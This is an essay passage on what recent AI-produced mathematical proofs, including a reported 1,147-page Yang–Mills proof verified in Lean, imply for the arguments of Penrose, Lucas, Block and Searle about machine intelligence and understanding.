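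OpenAI's AI later produced a proof in Yang–Mills theory, the mathematics that physicists use to describe the forces inside atomic nuclei. The written version is 1,147 pages long. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reported in November that physicists appointed by OpenAI had affirmed a version in Lean, a computer language for proofs, although OpenAI had not released the written one. Experts confirm that the formal statement in Lean expresses the problem they had in mind, and Lean's checking program then accepts each line of the proof only if it follows from earlier lines by fixed rules. Mathematicians trust this program more than a tired human reader of 1,147 pages, though nobody supposes that it understands physics.

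A proof of 1,147 pages is much harder to explain as the product of fast trial and error than a counterexample like the arrangement of points that disproves Erdős's conjecture, which someone might think took little insight to find.

These results count heavily against Penrose. They count less against Pearce, who already accepted that faster computers get better at mathematics. They do not affect Lucas's narrower claim, because the open problems mathematicians care about need not be sentences of the kind he described. They also count against Greenfield's worry, if she meant that machines without understanding would fail at unfamiliar problems. A problem that specialists have failed to solve for decades is unfamiliar in the most important respect, since no one could have shown the machine how to solve it.

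For the same reason, Block's argument about the lookup table gives no grounds for denying that these machines are intelligent. The table's makers had worked out every reply beforehand, but a machine that proves a theorem no one had proved before can't have been replaying the proof. The machine did learn from a vast amount of human mathematics, but mathematicians also learn from other people's work, and Block was willing to count a machine as intelligent if it learns and solves problems by general methods.

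AI systems have a mixed record on new ideas. Most human proofs recombine known methods, so a sceptic who says the AI proofs only do the same would need to say which kind of new idea AI will remain unable to produce. In Epoch's tests, models planning research tended to fall back on existing ideas. Models may do better at proofs, again, because a computer can check a proof but not a research plan. If so, the models lack practice with reliable feedback, a limit engineers can work on.

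None of this affects Searle's claim about minds. Suppose we give the man in his room rules for producing proofs in Lean instead of answers in Chinese. After a very long time he hands out the proof in Yang–Mills theory. The checker accepts it, and physicists start to use the result. The man has never heard of Yang–Mills theory and doesn't know that the symbols are a proof. Searle already assumed that the room's answers were as good as a native speaker's, so better answers give him no reason to change his mind.

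Silly mistakes by language models, which people often treat as a sign that the models never understood anything, don't support Searle's view either. On his view, a program that never made a mistake would understand no more than one that made them constantly, and people who do understand a subject still get things wrong. Searle could accept every result described here and maintain that no computer has ever understood a theorem, and mathematicians could agree with him while still building on the theorems that computers have proved.
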